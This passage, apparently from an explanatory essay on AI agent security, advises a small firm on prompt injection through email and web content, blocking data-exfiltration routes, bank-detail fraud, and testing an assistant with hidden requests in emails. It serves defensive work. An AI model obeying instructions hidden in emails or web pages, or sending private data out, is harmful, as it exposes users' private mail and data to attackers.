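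This firm would probably do best with two separate assistants. One reads the inbox and writes drafts but cannot send anything, open web pages or load outside images. The other searches the web and has no access to mail or company files. When the manager needs both, a person copies over only the relevant facts. Pasting a whole web page into the mail assistant would bring in untrusted text, but that assistant still couldn't send anything out by itself.

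Experience with commercial products supports blocking the routes by which data can leave. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated data theft, and writes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking such a route. He is more sceptical of "guardrail" products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in security. In published tests, the best agents of late 2026 resist far more than 95% of single attempts, so his claim that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent is out of date for them. The case for not combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out in one agent still holds, because one prepared attack can work repeatedly.

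The test covers only data theft. The fraudster with false bank details can succeed without hijacking anything, because an accurate summary of the dishonest email would repeat those details. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises people to verify urgent or pressuring messages through a trusted channel, such as a phone number they already know. The firm should do this for every change of bank details, even if the message does not seem urgent.

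The last step is to test whether the measures work. A colleague could send ten emails from a private address, each with a harmless hidden request, and see whether the mail assistant obeys. If it ignores all ten, that is encouraging, but the true success rate of such attacks could still be up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The settings are easier to test. The manager can ask the mail assistant to send a message and open a web page, and it should be unable to do either. Someone should repeat these tests every month or so, because the connectors between assistants and other apps can gain new powers without much notice.

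### What "low-risk tasks only" would cost

The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges in the agent guide that agents can automate repetitive, well-defined work, but tells organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Following this advice strictly would rule out many of the jobs businesses want agents to do. Bowley argues in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that Willison's test restricts business uses more than people appreciate. For example, an agent that handles invoices may need customer records, suppliers' documents and a way to reply.

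The loss is smaller if the agent prepares the work and a person completes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fully connected assistant would save the importing firm five hours a week on 40 emails a day. If someone spends 20 seconds checking and sending each draft, that takes about 67 minutes over a five-day week, so the firm keeps nearly four of the five hours. A company that wants to answer thousands of customers at night would lose more, because nobody is there to send the drafts.

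Some useful tasks need very little access. Bechtloff's agent looked for a moving company while he worked, and he learned it had found one when the company rang to ask for photographs of his flat. The agent had contacted strangers on his behalf, but it used throwaway contact details and had no means of payment, so the worst likely result was an unwanted phone call or a poor quotation.

"Low-risk" is hard to apply because it describes the task, while much of the danger comes from what the agent can access and do. Sorting an inbox sounds less risky than booking a holiday, but it exposes private mail to anyone who can write to the user. Comparing holiday prices exposes almost nothing if the agent cannot book. A better rule is for users to ask whether the agent will read strangers' text alongside private data, whether its actions could affect other people, and whether the user could undo the result.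 The agent guide also recommends something similar, which is to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

On that basis, the official rule is too strict for some uses and too loose for others. The purchasing manager could reasonably let an agent compare public prices all day, but should not let it accept a quotation, however small the order. The guide also recommends widening an agent's access in stages as the organisation gains experience. This is a good way to find ordinary mistakes, but a month without incidents is weaker evidence that the agent can resist attacks, because nobody may have tried one.
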